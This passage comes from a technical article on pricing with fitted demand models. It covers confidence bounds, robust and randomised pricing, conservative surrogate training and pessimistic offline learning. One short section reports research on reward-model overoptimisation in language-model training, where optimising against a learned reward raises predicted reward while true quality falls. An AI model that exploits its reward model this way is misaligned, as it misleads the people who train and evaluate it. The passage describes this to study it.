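Other models have the same weakness. If the last leaf of the tree contains 20 weeks, the standard error of its average is about 3.4 units and stays the same at every higher price, so with κ = 2 the lower bound at 3.00 is still 133 units. A Gaussian process's standard deviation grows away from the data, but only up to the prior value the analyst chose. With a prior mean of 150 units, a prior standard deviation of 50 and κ = 2, the lower bound on demand far from the data is 50 units at any price. The margin keeps rising with price, so the optimiser chooses the cap, where the lower bound on profit is 100. With the same mean and κ, the demand bound reaches zero only if the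 prior standard deviation is at least 75.

In *Stochastic Approach for Price Optimization Problems with Decision-dependent Uncertainty*, Hikima and Takeda (2023) let the scatter of demand vary with price. Their method doesn't guard against extrapolation errors because they assume that the seller knows the distribution of demand at every price.

### Lower bounds for a whole price list

Yabe, Ito and Fujimaki (2017), in *Robust Quadratic Programming for Price Optimization*, extended the lower bound to many products at once. They started from the optimiser of Ito and Fujimaki and considered every set of regression coefficients within a certain statistical distance of the fitted ones. For each price list p they took the lowest revenue that any of these coefficients would produce, which has an exact formula:

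predicted revenue − λ · √(pᵀΣp) · √(v(p)ᵀW⁻¹v(p)).

λ measures caution, as κ did above. The matrix Σ describes the weekly scatter in sales, so the first square root is the resulting standard deviation of revenue at these prices. The vector v(p) contains the terms of the regression, such as the prices and a constant, and W is the sum of their squares and products over the sales history. The second square root is therefore small for price lists like those in the sales history and large for unusual ones. With one product, the two roots multiply to the price times se(p), so the objective becomes the lower confidence bound above, for revenue instead of profit.

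The matrix W also accounts for unfamiliar combinations of prices, which a separate distance penalty on each price would miss. If a shop has nearly always charged the same price for two lagers, the term becomes very large when the optimiser sets different prices for them and stays moderate when it raises both together. If the two prices have never differed, W has no inverse and the analyst can't calculate the bound.

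The product of two square roots is awkward to optimise, so Yabe and colleagues replace it with a slightly larger quadratic expression containing an adjustable number. They then alternate between finding the best prices and resetting that number. Each round needs only the ordinary price optimiser, so a retailer can add the bound to its existing software. In a test with 20 products, this took a few rounds, each lasting a fraction of a second.

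The simulations used ten products with a list price of 1.00 and discounts down to 0.60, and models fitted to 50, 100 or 200 observations. Realised revenue was highest with λ between 2 and 4 in every case. With 50 observations, prices chosen without a bound earned much less than prices chosen with one, and the gap shrank as the data grew. Even with the best λ, revenue was 5 to 10 per cent below what a seller who knew the true demand could earn.

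Without a bound, predicted revenue was too high in 70 to 80 per cent of simulations. According to Yabe and colleagues' theory, as the data grow, this share should approach 50 per cent without a bound and about 2 per cent with a bound at λ = 2. The simulated shares were higher, but the gap closed quickly as λ increased. The simulated demand was linear, as the fitted model assumed, and the history contained every candidate price. The results are therefore good evidence that a lower bound helps against estimation error, but they don't show whether it helps when the model has the wrong functional form.

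Yabe and colleagues applied the same method to 50 beers from real sales records, limiting each price to between 60 and 100 per cent of its historical maximum. Without a bound, the optimiser priced 25 of the beers 11 to 40 per cent below their averages and the other 25 slightly above. With λ = 90, every price returned to within three per cent of its average. Some prices did not move steadily back as λ rose, and a higher λ can even push an individual price further from its average. One beer with an average price of 1,470 yen had an optimised price of 1,505 without a bound, 920 at λ = 30, 985 at λ = 60 and 1,438 at λ = 90. Yabe and colleagues attribute such reversals to cross-price effects, since a change in one beer's price alters the best prices of the others.

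For the beers, they tried no value of λ between 0 and 30, although values of 2 to 4 had worked best in the simulation. They could not test any of the beer prices in shops.

### Doubt about the functional form

A standard error that ignores uncertainty about the functional form is too small outside the observed range. Montgomery and Bradlow make this uncertainty grow outside that range by giving the demand equation *random coefficients*, which vary instead of being fixed. The ordinary double-log model is the special case in which the analyst is certain of the form.

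Growing doubt can give a finite best price even when estimated demand is inelastic, because it supplies the elasticity that the double-log curve lacks.

A simplified model, much cruder than Montgomery and Bradlow's, shows how. Suppose the double-log curve may break down at some price above 1.60, after which nobody buys the product. The probability that it still holds at price p is exp(−0.5 · (p − 1.6)), which is 82 per cent at 2.00 and 50 per cent at 3.00. Expected sales are the double-log prediction multiplied by this probability. If the estimated elasticity has size η, the elasticity of expected sales has size

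η + 0.5p,

which grows with the price and must eventually pass p/(p − c), the threshold at which the optimiser stops.

| Estimated elasticity | Best price without doubt | Best price with doubt | Realised profit with doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | none | 2.15 | 98 |
| −1.0 | none | 2.00 | 100 |
| −1.2 | 6.00 | 1.88 | 99 |

The proposed price also depends far less on the elasticity estimate, since all three estimates now give prices within 0.27 of one another.

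These good results depend on the assumed rate of breakdown, which, like λ, can't be estimated from the sales history. At an estimated elasticity of −1, doubling the rate lowers the best price from 2.00 to 1.62, and halving it raises the price to 2.56, where the shop would earn 69. An analyst could look for evidence in similar products sold over a wider range of prices.

Uncertainty about demand can raise the chosen price, depending on how it enters the model. Suppose the analyst puts a normal distribution around the logarithm of sales and lets its standard deviation s grow with the price. Expected sales are then exp(s²/2) times the median, because the distribution of sales has a long upper tail. At s = 1 they are 65 per cent higher than the median. A retailer that maximised expected profit would therefore charge more as its uncertainty grew. Uncertainty lowers the price only if the downside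 outweighs the upside, for example because sales can't rise with the price, or if the retailer is risk-averse. Kalyanam's study of semi-log and double-log demand considered this kind of choice for both risk-neutral and risk-averse decision makers.

### The worst case over a set of demand models

*Robust optimisation* does without probabilities. The analyst lists the demand models that seem plausible, called the *uncertainty set*, and the optimiser looks for the price whose lowest profit across the set is highest:

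maximise over p the minimum over D in the set of (p − 1) · D(p).

If the set consists of the linear, exponential and double-log curves, the worst case is always the linear curve, because the three curves touch at 1.50 and the linear curve lies below the other two at every other price. The optimiser therefore chooses 2.00.

Worst-case pricing finds the best price here because the set contains the true curve and the true curve is the lowest. If the analyst had considered only the exponential and double-log curves, the exponential would be the worst case, and the optimiser would choose 2.50 and earn 75. Maximising the average of those two curves would lead to the cap and earn nothing. If the set also contained a curve on which every customer leaves for a neighbouring shop above 1.65, the optimiser would choose 1.65 and earn 88.

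The set can also contain one functional form with a range of coefficients. If the slope of the linear curve lies between −74 and −126, the worst case at any price above 1.50 is −126. The chosen price is then 1.85, the same as with a lower confidence bound at κ = 1.

Mai and Jaillet (2019), in *Robust Product-line Pricing under Generalized Extreme Value Models*, study worst-case pricing under a family of customer-choice models that includes the logit. When the products in each group share the same price sensitivity and the uncertainty about each group is separate, the worst-case solution adds one common markup to the unit cost of every product in a group. Setting only one markup per group leaves few ways for errors in individual products' demand estimates to distort prices. The markup can still be badly wrong if the model underestimates how many shoppers would leave when the whole group becomes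 more expensive.

Several recent papers build uncertainty sets with *conformal prediction*, which finds a margin large enough to cover, say, 90 per cent of a model's errors on withheld data. Examples include *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) and *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026). In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) ask which prediction sets are best for a decision maker who wants to avoid bad outcomes, and propose a method called Risk-Averse Calibration in place of sets built from rules of thumb.

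The standard guarantee of conformal prediction applies only to new cases that come from the same source as the withheld ones, even though the method makes few assumptions about the model and so suits problems where the functional form is in doubt. In the running example, a 90 per cent margin from weeks priced between 1.40 and 1.60 would be about 25 units either side. If the retailer applied that margin to the double-log curve at 3.00, it would expect to sell between 50 and 100 units but would sell none. *Distributionally robust optimisation*, which guards against a set of probability distributions, has the same difficulty if the set consists of distributions close to the past record. The retailer cannot tell from that record how wide the set should be at 3.00.

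### Randomising over price lists

Robust optimisation normally produces a single price list. *Randomized Robust Price Optimization* (Guan and Mišić, 2023) shows that a retailer can often guarantee more revenue by using several lists and choosing how often each one applies. Suppose one list earns 100 per store under demand model A and 40 under model B, and another earns 40 under A and 100 under B. Either list alone guarantees 40. Using each list in half the stores earns an average of 70 per store under either model, because each model is bad for only one list.

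A chain could do this by dividing its regions or weeks in the right proportions. An online shop could show different prices to different customers at random, as many already do in experiments.

Randomising gains nothing if the retailer can charge any price between two allowed prices and every possible revenue curve is concave (it bends downwards throughout). Guan and Mišić prove this by replacing the random prices with their average, which earns at least as much under every curve. In the running example, alternating between 1.80 and 2.20 earns an average of 96 a week, while a steady 2.00 earns 100. Revenue curves from semi-log and double-log demand models are often not concave, and a retailer limited to a short list of prices cannot charge every price in between.

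In simulations with 5 to 20 products, Guan and Mišić capped the sum of the percentage errors in the coefficients at a budget θ. Randomising prices raised guaranteed revenue by at most 8.5 per cent on average for linear demand, but by as much as 925 per cent for double-log and 8,875 per cent for semi-log demand.

The largest percentages come from guarantees that were close to zero. With 20 products, semi-log demand and θ = 2, the fitted model predicted revenue of about 411 billion from the ordinary optimal prices. A fixed robust list guaranteed 6 million, and the randomised lists guaranteed 201 million, only about 0.05 per cent of the prediction. The uncertainty set was extremely pessimistic because it measured errors relative to each coefficient, and the intercept in a semi-log model is on a logarithmic scale. Intercepts in these simulations were between 8 and 10. If an intercept of 9 is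 wrong by 100 per cent, predicted sales change by a factor of about 8,000, which few retailers would consider plausible for a product they already sell.

Guan and Mišić fitted demand models to the sales of eleven orange juices at Dominick's and gave each juice five candidate prices, from its lowest past price to its highest. Randomising the prices raised guaranteed revenue by 18 to 47 per cent over a fixed robust price list with the semi-log model, and by 28 to 92 per cent with the double-log model.

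One of these solutions, for double-log demand with θ = 0.8, uses six price lists, each of which sets every juice at its lowest or highest past price. One juice would cost 0.52 in about 30 per cent of stores and 2.69 in the rest. Guan and Mišić prove that when revenue follows a double-log model, some optimal solution always uses only extreme prices. All the prices stay inside their observed ranges, but a list with eleven products at their extremes is unlikely to resemble any past week. This kind of robustness protects against errors in the coefficients, but it relies on the double-log form for the price combinations with the least data.

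Shoppers may also notice that prices are random. Guan and Mišić acknowledge that random prices can seem unfair, and that their demand models leave out customers who travel to a cheaper store or wait for a cheaper week.

### Guarantees from limits on the slope

A retailer that doesn't trust any functional form can guarantee itself a minimum profit if it knows roughly how fast sales fall as the price rises. In the running example, where the shop was assumed to lose at most 150 units per 1.00 increase, the price with the highest guaranteed profit was 1.77. In *Guarantees in price experimentation*, Malladi works out what such a retailer should do after seeing its sales at the new price.

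The best rule is to repeat the calculation from the latest price and sales, each time assuming that sales will fall at the fastest possible rate. Since they usually fall more slowly, the firm sells more than it assumed and has reason to raise the price again. In the example, the true rate is 100 units per 1.00, and the steps get smaller:

| Step | Price | Realised profit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.60 | 84.0 |
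| 1 | 1.77 | 94.6 |
| 2 | 1.79 | 95.8 |
| Limit | 1.80 | 96.0 |

Profit never falls, because the firm changes its price only when the new one would earn at least as much even in the worst case. Once the price has risen this way, it never passes the best price.

The firm can calculate in advance how much it might give up. If sales fall by between a and b units per 1.00 increase, its long-run profit is at least

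4ab / (a + b)²

of the highest profit possible. With a = 100 and b = 150 this is 96 per cent, which is exactly what the shop ends up with, so the formula can't be improved. With a = 50 and b = 200 the guarantee falls to 64 per cent. Knowing that the demand curve bends in a particular direction would not raise the guaranteed share, although it can change the prices along the way. Malladi suggests that a firm facing a low guarantee might do better to pay for customer surveys or market research that narrow the range.

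The theory assumes that a firm learns its exact demand at a price as soon as it charges that price. In the example, expected sales fall by only three units between the first and second steps, while weekly sales typically differ from their average by 15 units. The shop would have to collect many weeks of sales at each price, or risk treating a lucky week as evidence for another increase. The limit b also has to hold at every price up to the one the firm chooses, and a competitor priced just above 1.60 would violate it.

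### The profit that caution gives up

Protecting against the worst case costs money when the worst case doesn't happen. If demand in the running example followed the double-log curve, the robust price of 2.00 would earn 112.5 a week, while a price at the cap of 3.00 would earn 150.

A retailer can limit this loss by minimising the largest possible regret instead of maximising the lowest profit. Guan and Mišić mention this alternative from earlier work by Cohen, Lobel and Perakis (2018). With the same three curves and the same cap, the price with the smallest maximum regret is about 2.42. At that price, the shop earns at most 18 a week less than it would at the best price for whichever curve is true. But if true demand is linear, it earns 82, less than the 84 it would earn at 1.60, the highest price it has already charged. Minimising regret gives optimistic curves more influence, so it protects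 less against the errors that cause extreme prices.

Caution costs more in the orange juice results as the uncertainty set grows. In the next table, 100 is the revenue the double-log model predicts from its ordinary optimal prices.

| Budget θ | Fixed robust list, if the fitted model is right | Randomised lists, if the fitted model is right | Ordinary list, worst case | Fixed robust list, worst case | Randomised lists, worst case |
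|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83 | 95 | 50 | 51 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 62 | 14 | 21 | 31 |
| 2.0 | 34 | 60 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

At the smallest budget, randomising gives up about 5 per cent of predicted revenue and raises the guarantee from 50 to 65, which looks worthwhile. The fixed robust list gives up 17 per cent and barely raises the guarantee. With a budget of 2, the fixed list gives up two thirds of predicted revenue to raise the guarantee from 3 to 4, which would be hard to justify.

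These comparisons measure the revenue lost to caution using the fitted model, whose accuracy is in doubt. Guan and Mišić also compared the methods on recorded revenue. For each store, they fitted a demand model to the first half of its price lists, used the next quarter of the lists to choose the size of the uncertainty set, and had each method choose a list from the final quarter. They scored each choice by the revenue the store took in the weeks when it used that list. The table gives the average gain over the ordinary optimiser and, in brackets, the average after removing the most extreme 10 per cent of stores.

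| Demand model | Fixed robust list | Randomised lists |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-log | 1.5% (0.2%) | 4.7% (1.4%) |
| Double-log | 14.3% (3.8%) | 11.9% (5.4%) |

The cautious methods earned more on average than the ordinary optimiser, though a few stores account for much of the gain, especially with the fixed robust list. For the double-log model, the best approach was to use whichever of the two robust methods had done better in the middle quarter, which produced an average gain of 16.6 per cent. For the semi-log model, this approach did worse than always randomising.

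Guan and Mišić say the comparison is noisy. Almost every price list appeared in only one week, so a promotion display or a busy holiday could decide which method looked better. The comparison also measures revenue, and a grocer with thin margins can raise revenue while losing profit. The budgets they tried included zero, which makes the robust methods the same as the ordinary optimiser, so the gains are evidence only for caution whose amount is chosen from data.

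The test also could not produce the kind of failure that worst-case pricing is meant to prevent. Each method chose among roughly 29 price lists that a manager had already used, so none could propose a price like 3.00 in the running example. Caution still helped, even though this restriction limited the damage a bad model could do.

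## Optimising other learned predictors, and models trained to be pessimistic

Penalties, lower bounds and worst-case methods change how the optimiser uses the fitted demand model, but not the model itself. Researchers who use learned models to design molecules, materials and robots have met the same failure as retailers, and some of them instead train the model to give low predictions where it has little data. An ordinary optimiser can then search it more safely.

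### Designing from a fixed dataset

*Offline model-based optimisation* means searching for the best design using only a fixed set of past measurements. The design might be a protein, a superconducting material or the shape of a robot. An engineer fits a *surrogate*, a learned model that stands in for the true objective, and looks for the design with the highest predicted score. A retailer who optimises prices against old sales records has the same problem, with a price list as the design and profit as the score. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field and uses the term *objective hacking* for a search that exploits the surrogate's errors in regions without data.

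When the surrogate is a neural network, the usual search method is *gradient ascent*. It starts from a known design x and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the predicted score rises fastest:

x ← x + r · ∇f̂(x),

where f̂ is the surrogate, ∇f̂ is its gradient and r sets the size of the step. For a single product, this means raising the price for as long as predicted profit rises. On the double-log curve of the running example, a search that starts at 1.50 passes the best price, 2.00, while predicted profit is still climbing at a rate of 56 per 1.00 of price. True profit falls from there on, but the search only uses the surrogate, so it continues to the cap.

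When a design has many inputs, the search can go wrong in many more directions. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, point out that valid designs often occupy a thin region among all possible inputs, so any overestimate just outside it can lead the search out of that region. One of their tests was to choose 60 measurements of a robot's body so that it moved well. The best design in the dataset scored 0.565. Gradient ascent on an ordinary network proposed 128 designs, the best of which scored only 0.293 on average.

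### Conservative objective models

Trabucco and colleagues' remedy, the *conservative objective model*, changes how the network learns. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take designs from the data and compute the squared error between their predicted and measured scores, as in ordinary regression.
2. From each of these designs, run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the network in its current state. This leads to designs that a later search would probably find and that the network may overrate.
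3. Subtract the average prediction for the designs in the data from the average prediction for the designs found by ascent, and multiply the difference by a weight α.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the sum of the squared error and this extra term, then start again.

Writing x for the designs in the data, y for their measured scores and x′ for the designs found by ascent, the network minimises

½ · mean of (f̂(x) − y)² + α · (mean of f̂(x′) − mean of f̂(x)).

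The extra term pushes predictions down at x′ and up at x. Without the upward push, training could also lower the predictions for familiar designs. Step 2 uses the current network each time, so it keeps finding new overrated designs as training corrects the old ones.

After training, the final search starts from the best measured design and again takes 50 steps of gradient ascent. Trabucco and colleagues keep the number of steps the same so that the search stays in the region where training has lowered the predictions. A retailer would lose this protection by training a model against price changes of 10 per cent and then letting the optimiser make changes of 50 per cent.

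If α is too small, the network's predictions for unfamiliar designs are still too high, and if α is too large, the search stays within the data. The right value also depends on the scale of the scores. Trabucco and colleagues therefore rescale the scores and set a limit τ on the difference between the two average predictions, and the algorithm adjusts α to respect that limit. They used τ = 0.5 for all tasks with continuous inputs and τ = 2 for all tasks with discrete inputs.

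They also prove that, if α is large enough, the average prediction for the designs found by ascent is no higher than their average true score. The proof relies on a simplified mathematical description of neural networks and on limits on how fast the true score can change. The result applies only to the average, so the network may still overrate an individual design.

### Pessimistic training in the running example

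Trabucco and colleagues' network predicts the score directly, but a retailer would usually fit a model to unit sales and apply the extra term to predicted profit. Suppose sales in the hundred weeks average out exactly to true demand, and step 2 always finds the current model's best price, up to the cap of 3.00. The next table shows where each demand curve settles.

| Weight α | Linear: price | Predicted profit | Realised profit | Double-log: price | Predicted profit | Realised profit |
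|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 100 | 100 | 3.00 | 150 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.92 | 95 | 99 | 3.00 | 125 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 87 | 96 | 2.45 | 94 | 80 |
| 1 | 1.74 | 84 | 93 | 2.12 | 87 | 99 |

The extra term works by making the fitted curve steeper. At α = 1, the slope of the linear fit is about −153 instead of −100, but the residual standard deviation rises only from 15.0 to 15.3 units. The model can therefore become much more pessimistic while fitting the sales history almost as well, so the history can't determine α, just as it couldn't determine the penalty weight λ.

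Pessimistic training does not improve the tree. If its last leaf contains 20 of the hundred weeks, a weight of 1 lowers the predicted sales in that leaf by about nine units, at both 1.60 and 3.00, and the optimiser still chooses the cap. The training helps only if the model can lower its predictions far from the data without lowering them nearby. A completely flexible model would have the opposite fault. Without fitting the data any worse, it could predict zero sales at every price the shop had never charged, and the optimiser would then never try a new price. A neural network lies between the two. The range of prices over which it is pessimistic depends on how smooth the network is, not on how customers behave.

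In pricing, the limit τ caps how far the model's predicted profit may exceed average past profit. If the retailer sets it at 10 a week, the linear curve leads to a price of 1.75, which earns 94, and the double-log curve leads to 2.02, which earns 100. The tree could meet that limit only by predicting fewer than 40 units in its last leaf, where the shop actually sells about 140. Setting τ to the largest achievable gain doesn't ensure the right price. The best price earns about 25 a week more than the shop has averaged, but with τ at 25 the double-log curve leads to 2.68, where the shop would earn 54.

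### Benchmark scores in 2021 and 2026

Trabucco and colleagues tested conservative models on seven tasks from Design-Bench, a benchmark that withholds the best designs from the data and scores the designs each method proposes. Each method proposed 128 designs, and its result was the true score of the best one, averaged over eight trials. Conservative models came within one standard deviation of the best result on four of the seven tasks. Their average normalised score was 0.985, against 0.852 for the runner-up, which was gradient ascent on the average of several ordinary networks. The conservative models' results also changed less with the number of ascent steps, which is valuable in practice because an engineer who can't measure true scores can't tell when to stop a search that is getting worse.

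Newer comparisons are less favourable to conservative models. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, ranked 25 methods on five Design-Bench tasks, taking most of the older methods' scores from an earlier paper. Conservative models had an average rank of 10.3, only slightly better than plain gradient ascent at 12.0. A method that learns to rank designs came second, with an average rank of 4.8.

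| Task | Best design in the data | Plain gradient ascent | Conservative model | Learning to rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot | 0.565 | 0.273 | 0.916 | 0.920 |
| D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.853 | 0.949 | 0.958 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.510 | 0.460 | 0.509 |
| DNA, length 8 | 0.439 | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.977 |
| DNA, length 10 | 0.467 | 0.646 | 0.644 | 0.655 |

On both robot tasks, plain ascent did worse than the best design in the data, and training the model to be pessimistic fixed the problem. On the DNA tasks, the two methods performed about equally. One likely reason is that the DNA dataset contains about half of all possible sequences of length 8 (32,898 of 65,536), so a search rarely gets far from a measured sequence. The robot datasets cover their design spaces much more sparsely, with about 10,000 designs described by 56 or 60 numbers each.

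Coverage doesn't explain the superconductor result, where plain ascent beat the conservative model despite 86 inputs and only about 17,000 examples. The scoring may be part of the reason. In the 2021 version of this task, the "true" temperature of a new material came from a random forest, whose predictions level off away from its training data. Laboratory measurements of extreme designs might have been much lower.

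Scoring only the best of 128 proposals also favours bold methods, since the other 127 can fail without lowering the score. Trabucco and colleagues defend this on the grounds that real projects often test a batch of designs and use the best. A retailer who puts one price list into every store would care more about the typical proposal. Design-Bench also scores the median proposal, but researchers quote that score less often.

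Several later methods add other controls to training. *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (2025) limits the size of the surrogate's gradient, and *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* (2025) penalises a measure of the model's sensitivity. Both add to existing optimisers, so an engineer could combine them with a conservative model.

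Qian and colleagues' own method had the best average rank, 3.1. It focuses on where a surrogate needs to be accurate, because accuracy on average isn't enough for optimisation, even in simple problems. They cite a proof by Balkanski and Singer about a class of bowl-shaped functions with values between 0 and 1. A program can learn these functions well from a moderate number of random samples, and can easily find the minimum if it can query the function. But no program can guarantee finding a point whose value is much closer than 0.5 to the minimum from the samples alone, because they rarely reveal the features that determine where the minimum lies.

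They then show that the model only needs to be accurate along the path of the search. For gradient ascent on a concave objective, if the predicted gradient is wrong by at most ζ at every point the search visits, the value lost after many steps is at most about ζ times the width of the search range. On the double-log curve, the predicted slope of profit is wrong by at most 7.9 at prices between 1.40 and 1.60, so a search within that range loses at most 1.6 of profit a week. If the search continues to 3.00, the slope error reaches 225 and the bound is too large to be useful.

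A retailer can't check this condition, because the part of the path that matters lies beyond the recorded prices. Qian and colleagues can't check it either. Their method uses the data to build paths that step from poor designs to better ones nearby, then trains a generative model to continue them. They describe the theorem as motivation for this method, not proof of it.

### Learning to rank designs

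An optimiser needs to know which option is best, not what each is worth. Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, argue that engineers should therefore train surrogates to put designs in the right order. Their method takes the top fifth of the measured designs and pairs most of them with designs from the rest. For each pair the network pays a penalty of

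max(0, β − (score of the better design − score of the worse one)),

which is zero once the better design leads by the margin β. One pair in ten consists of two top designs, which helps the network to distinguish among good options.

On the five Design-Bench tasks in the table above, this method had the best average rank among seven methods, 1.6, followed by an earlier ranking method by Tan and colleagues with 2.6. Lyu and colleagues claim in the abstract that their method beats twenty others, but their main results compare it with six, none of which are conservative models. In their theoretical argument, they compare upper limits on the errors of ranking and regression, but a smaller upper limit for ranking doesn't prove that its actual errors are smaller. Ranking has the advantage only under certain conditions, including that the good designs don't differ too much from the training data.

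Their other main result is that, for any method that learns from a fixed dataset, the guarantee on the surrogate's ordering weakens as the near-best designs get farther from the data. They illustrated this with a standard test function of two inputs, giving each method only the worst 60 per cent of the points. Ranking errors grew with distance from the data for ordinary regression and for both ranking methods. Lyu and colleagues conclude that no offline method can avoid over-optimistic extrapolation when the good designs are far enough from the data.

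Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, give an exact version of the argument for ranking. A surrogate always picks an option within ε of the best from any list if and only if it never reverses the order of two options whose true values differ by more than ε. A surrogate can explain nearly all the variation in the data and still pick the worst option. In 432 fitted surrogates across six sets of conditions, Ma and Zhao compared R², the share of variation a model explains, with the regret from using the model. In the worst case, the rank correlation between the two was 0.33. Checks on the options the surrogate chose predicted regret much better, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 when Ma and Zhao could take enough measurements.

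Ranking wouldn't fix the running example. In the history, higher prices always earn more on average than lower ones, and the linear, exponential and double-log curves all reproduce that order. The curves differ on the order of 2.00, 2.50 and 3.00, but the history has no pairs from which to learn that order. A model trained only on the order of past prices would learn that higher is better and rank the cap first.

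Weekly noise makes even the familiar pairs unreliable. A week at 1.60 earns 9 more than a week at 1.50 on average, but chance variation would reverse their order about 22 per cent of the time. Scores from a ranking model also have no units, so a retailer can't use them to judge whether a new price would earn enough to cover the cost of changing the labels.

### Pessimism in reinforcement learning

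The term that lowers predictions in a conservative objective model comes from *offline reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns to act from a fixed record of past actions and their results. The program estimates the value of each action, meaning the total reward expected from then on, and chooses the action with the highest estimate. Overestimates can do more damage here than in a single design decision, because training computes an action's value partly from the highest estimated value at the next step. An overestimate for an action that nobody ever took can therefore spread to the estimates for earlier actions.

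Conservative Q-learning (Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adds a training term that lowers the estimated values of actions the program would favour, compared with the values of actions in the record. Trabucco and colleagues adapted both this term and its mathematical analysis. In pricing, errors could also spread from week to week, because stocking up in one week affects sales in the next, and a retailer planning a sequence of promotions has to estimate the value of future weeks too.

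The theory also explains when pessimism is enough. Let L(p) be a pessimistic estimate of profit that never exceeds the true profit π(p), and let p̂ be the price that maximises it. Then

π(p̂) ≥ L(p̂) ≥ L(p*),

where p* is the best price. The first step holds because L never overestimates, and the second because p̂ has the highest L. The regret, π(p*) − π(p̂), is therefore at most

π(p*) − L(p*).

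This depends only on how pessimistic the estimate is at the best price. An ordinary optimiser needs accurate predictions everywhere it might search, but a pessimistic one can be very uncertain about bad prices without doing worse. Jin, Yang and Wang proved a version of this result for sequences of decisions in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2021). The data need to cover only the actions of one good policy.

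Suppose that the linear model's predictions in the running example are within two standard errors of the truth at every price, and that the retailer subtracts two standard errors. The pessimistic estimate is then at most four standard errors below true profit, so the regret is at most four times the standard error at the best price. That limit would be 7 a week if the best price were 1.60, but the best price is 2.00, where the standard error is 13.1 and the limit is 52. If the retailer assumes only that demand never rises with price, the pessimistic estimate at 2.00 is zero and the limit is 100, the whole profit. Pessimism protects a retailer against bad prices outside the data but can't reliably find a good price there.

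The inequality also fails if L is too high anywhere the optimiser can reach. With α = 0.5, the pessimistically trained double-log model in the table above still predicts 94 at a price where the shop earns 80.

### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models optimise a learned predictor when they train with human feedback. They ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a *reward model* to predict which answer people would prefer, and adjust the language model to produce answers with high predicted reward. If they adjust it too far, predicted reward keeps rising while people's opinion of the answers falls.

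Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage, so they let one large reward model play the part of the people and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. They could then optimise against a small model and read off the "true" reward from the large one. They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by a distance d, the square root of a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. When they generated several answers and kept the one with the highest predicted reward, the true reward followed the curve

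d · (a − b·d),

where a and b depend on the reward model. The curve rises at first, peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the term b·d became b·log d, but again the true reward first rose and then fell.

True profit in the running example has the first form. If m is the margin, p − 1, profit is m · (200 − 100m), which peaks at a margin of 1.00 and returns to zero at 2.00. In both cases the first part of the move is a real improvement, but continuing past the peak does damage. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models and more training data raised the peak. Penalising distance from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping early, and did not measurably increase true reward at a given distance.

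Later researchers tried trusting an answer only if several reward models all rated it highly. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that this reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the models tend to share errors. A retailer could make the same mistake by relying on agreement among ten boosted-tree models fitted to its sales history. All ten would predict flat demand above the highest past price, so their agreement would not be evidence that customers would keep buying at higher prices.

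### Differences between prices and other designs

Prices are easier to search than robot bodies. For a single product, a program can evaluate every price from 1.00 to 3.00 in steps of 0.01 with 201 predictions, so it doesn't need gradient ascent to find the prices where the model's predictions are too high. The retailer also knows that a higher price shouldn't increase sales, and that dangerous overestimates usually occur at high prices. An engineer working with an 86-input description of a material has no such simple guide.

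This knowledge reduces the need for a neural network. Kim and colleagues found few applications of offline model-based optimisation to choosing the settings of learning algorithms. They suggest that methods built on neural networks may not suit problems whose inputs are a few simple numbers, and the price of one product is such an input. The networks in Trabucco and colleagues' tests had two layers of 2,048 units, with over four million connections between those layers alone. A shop with a hundred weeks of sales has far too little data to train one for a single product. A chain that pools data from thousands of products might have enough, but it would then have to trust the model to transfer price responses from one product to another.

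A retailer can't control every input to a demand model. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *ROMO*, study designs that are partly fixed by the environment, such as a boiler whose operator can't alter the air temperature. Similarly, a retailer setting prices for a wet week in July can't change the weather or the season. The best week on record may have been in December, so the search has to start from an ordinary July week instead. Chen and colleagues found that conservative methods often fail from such mediocre starting points. The search may have to pass through unfamiliar designs to reach a good one, and these methods stop it by lowering the predictions for unfamiliar designs. Their alternative bases each prediction partly on the most similar designs in the data. With one product, the retailer can avoid the problem by checking every price, but that isn't possible with fifty.

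Noise and confounding are more serious obstacles. Design-Bench provides thousands of designs whose scores don't depend on the season, but a week's profit does. If a retailer copied Lyu and colleagues' method and used the most profitable fifth of weeks as examples of good pricing, many of those weeks would be profitable because of Christmas, hot weather or luck. The model would learn to prefer whatever prices the shop happened to charge then.

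Pessimistic training doesn't correct such errors, because it treats the recorded data as correct and lowers predictions elsewhere. Suppose again that stocking up during promotions had steepened the fitted slope to −500, so that the optimiser wrongly cut the price to 1.40. With α = 1, the slope becomes about −487 and the proposed price stays at 1.40. The extra term hardly changes the model because the proposed price is within the recorded data.

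None of the experiments on conservative or ranking models described above involved shop prices, so they don't measure how much such training would earn a retailer. The running example suggests that, for a model with a handful of coefficients, conservative training has about the same effect as a simpler correction. At α = 1, it mainly makes the demand curve steeper, which a retailer could also do with the adjustment of Albert and colleagues or a lower confidence bound. Those are easier to explain to a manager and don't require retraining the model. The case for conservative training is stronger where a chain already uses a large network to predict demand for many products, because nobody can adjust such a network's price response by changing one coefficient.

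## Checking proposed prices against the sales history

The retailer can compare a price list with the sales history before changing any labels, whichever method produced the list. The quickest checks need only the recorded prices, and the later ones involve refitting the demand model.

### Limits and nearest past lists

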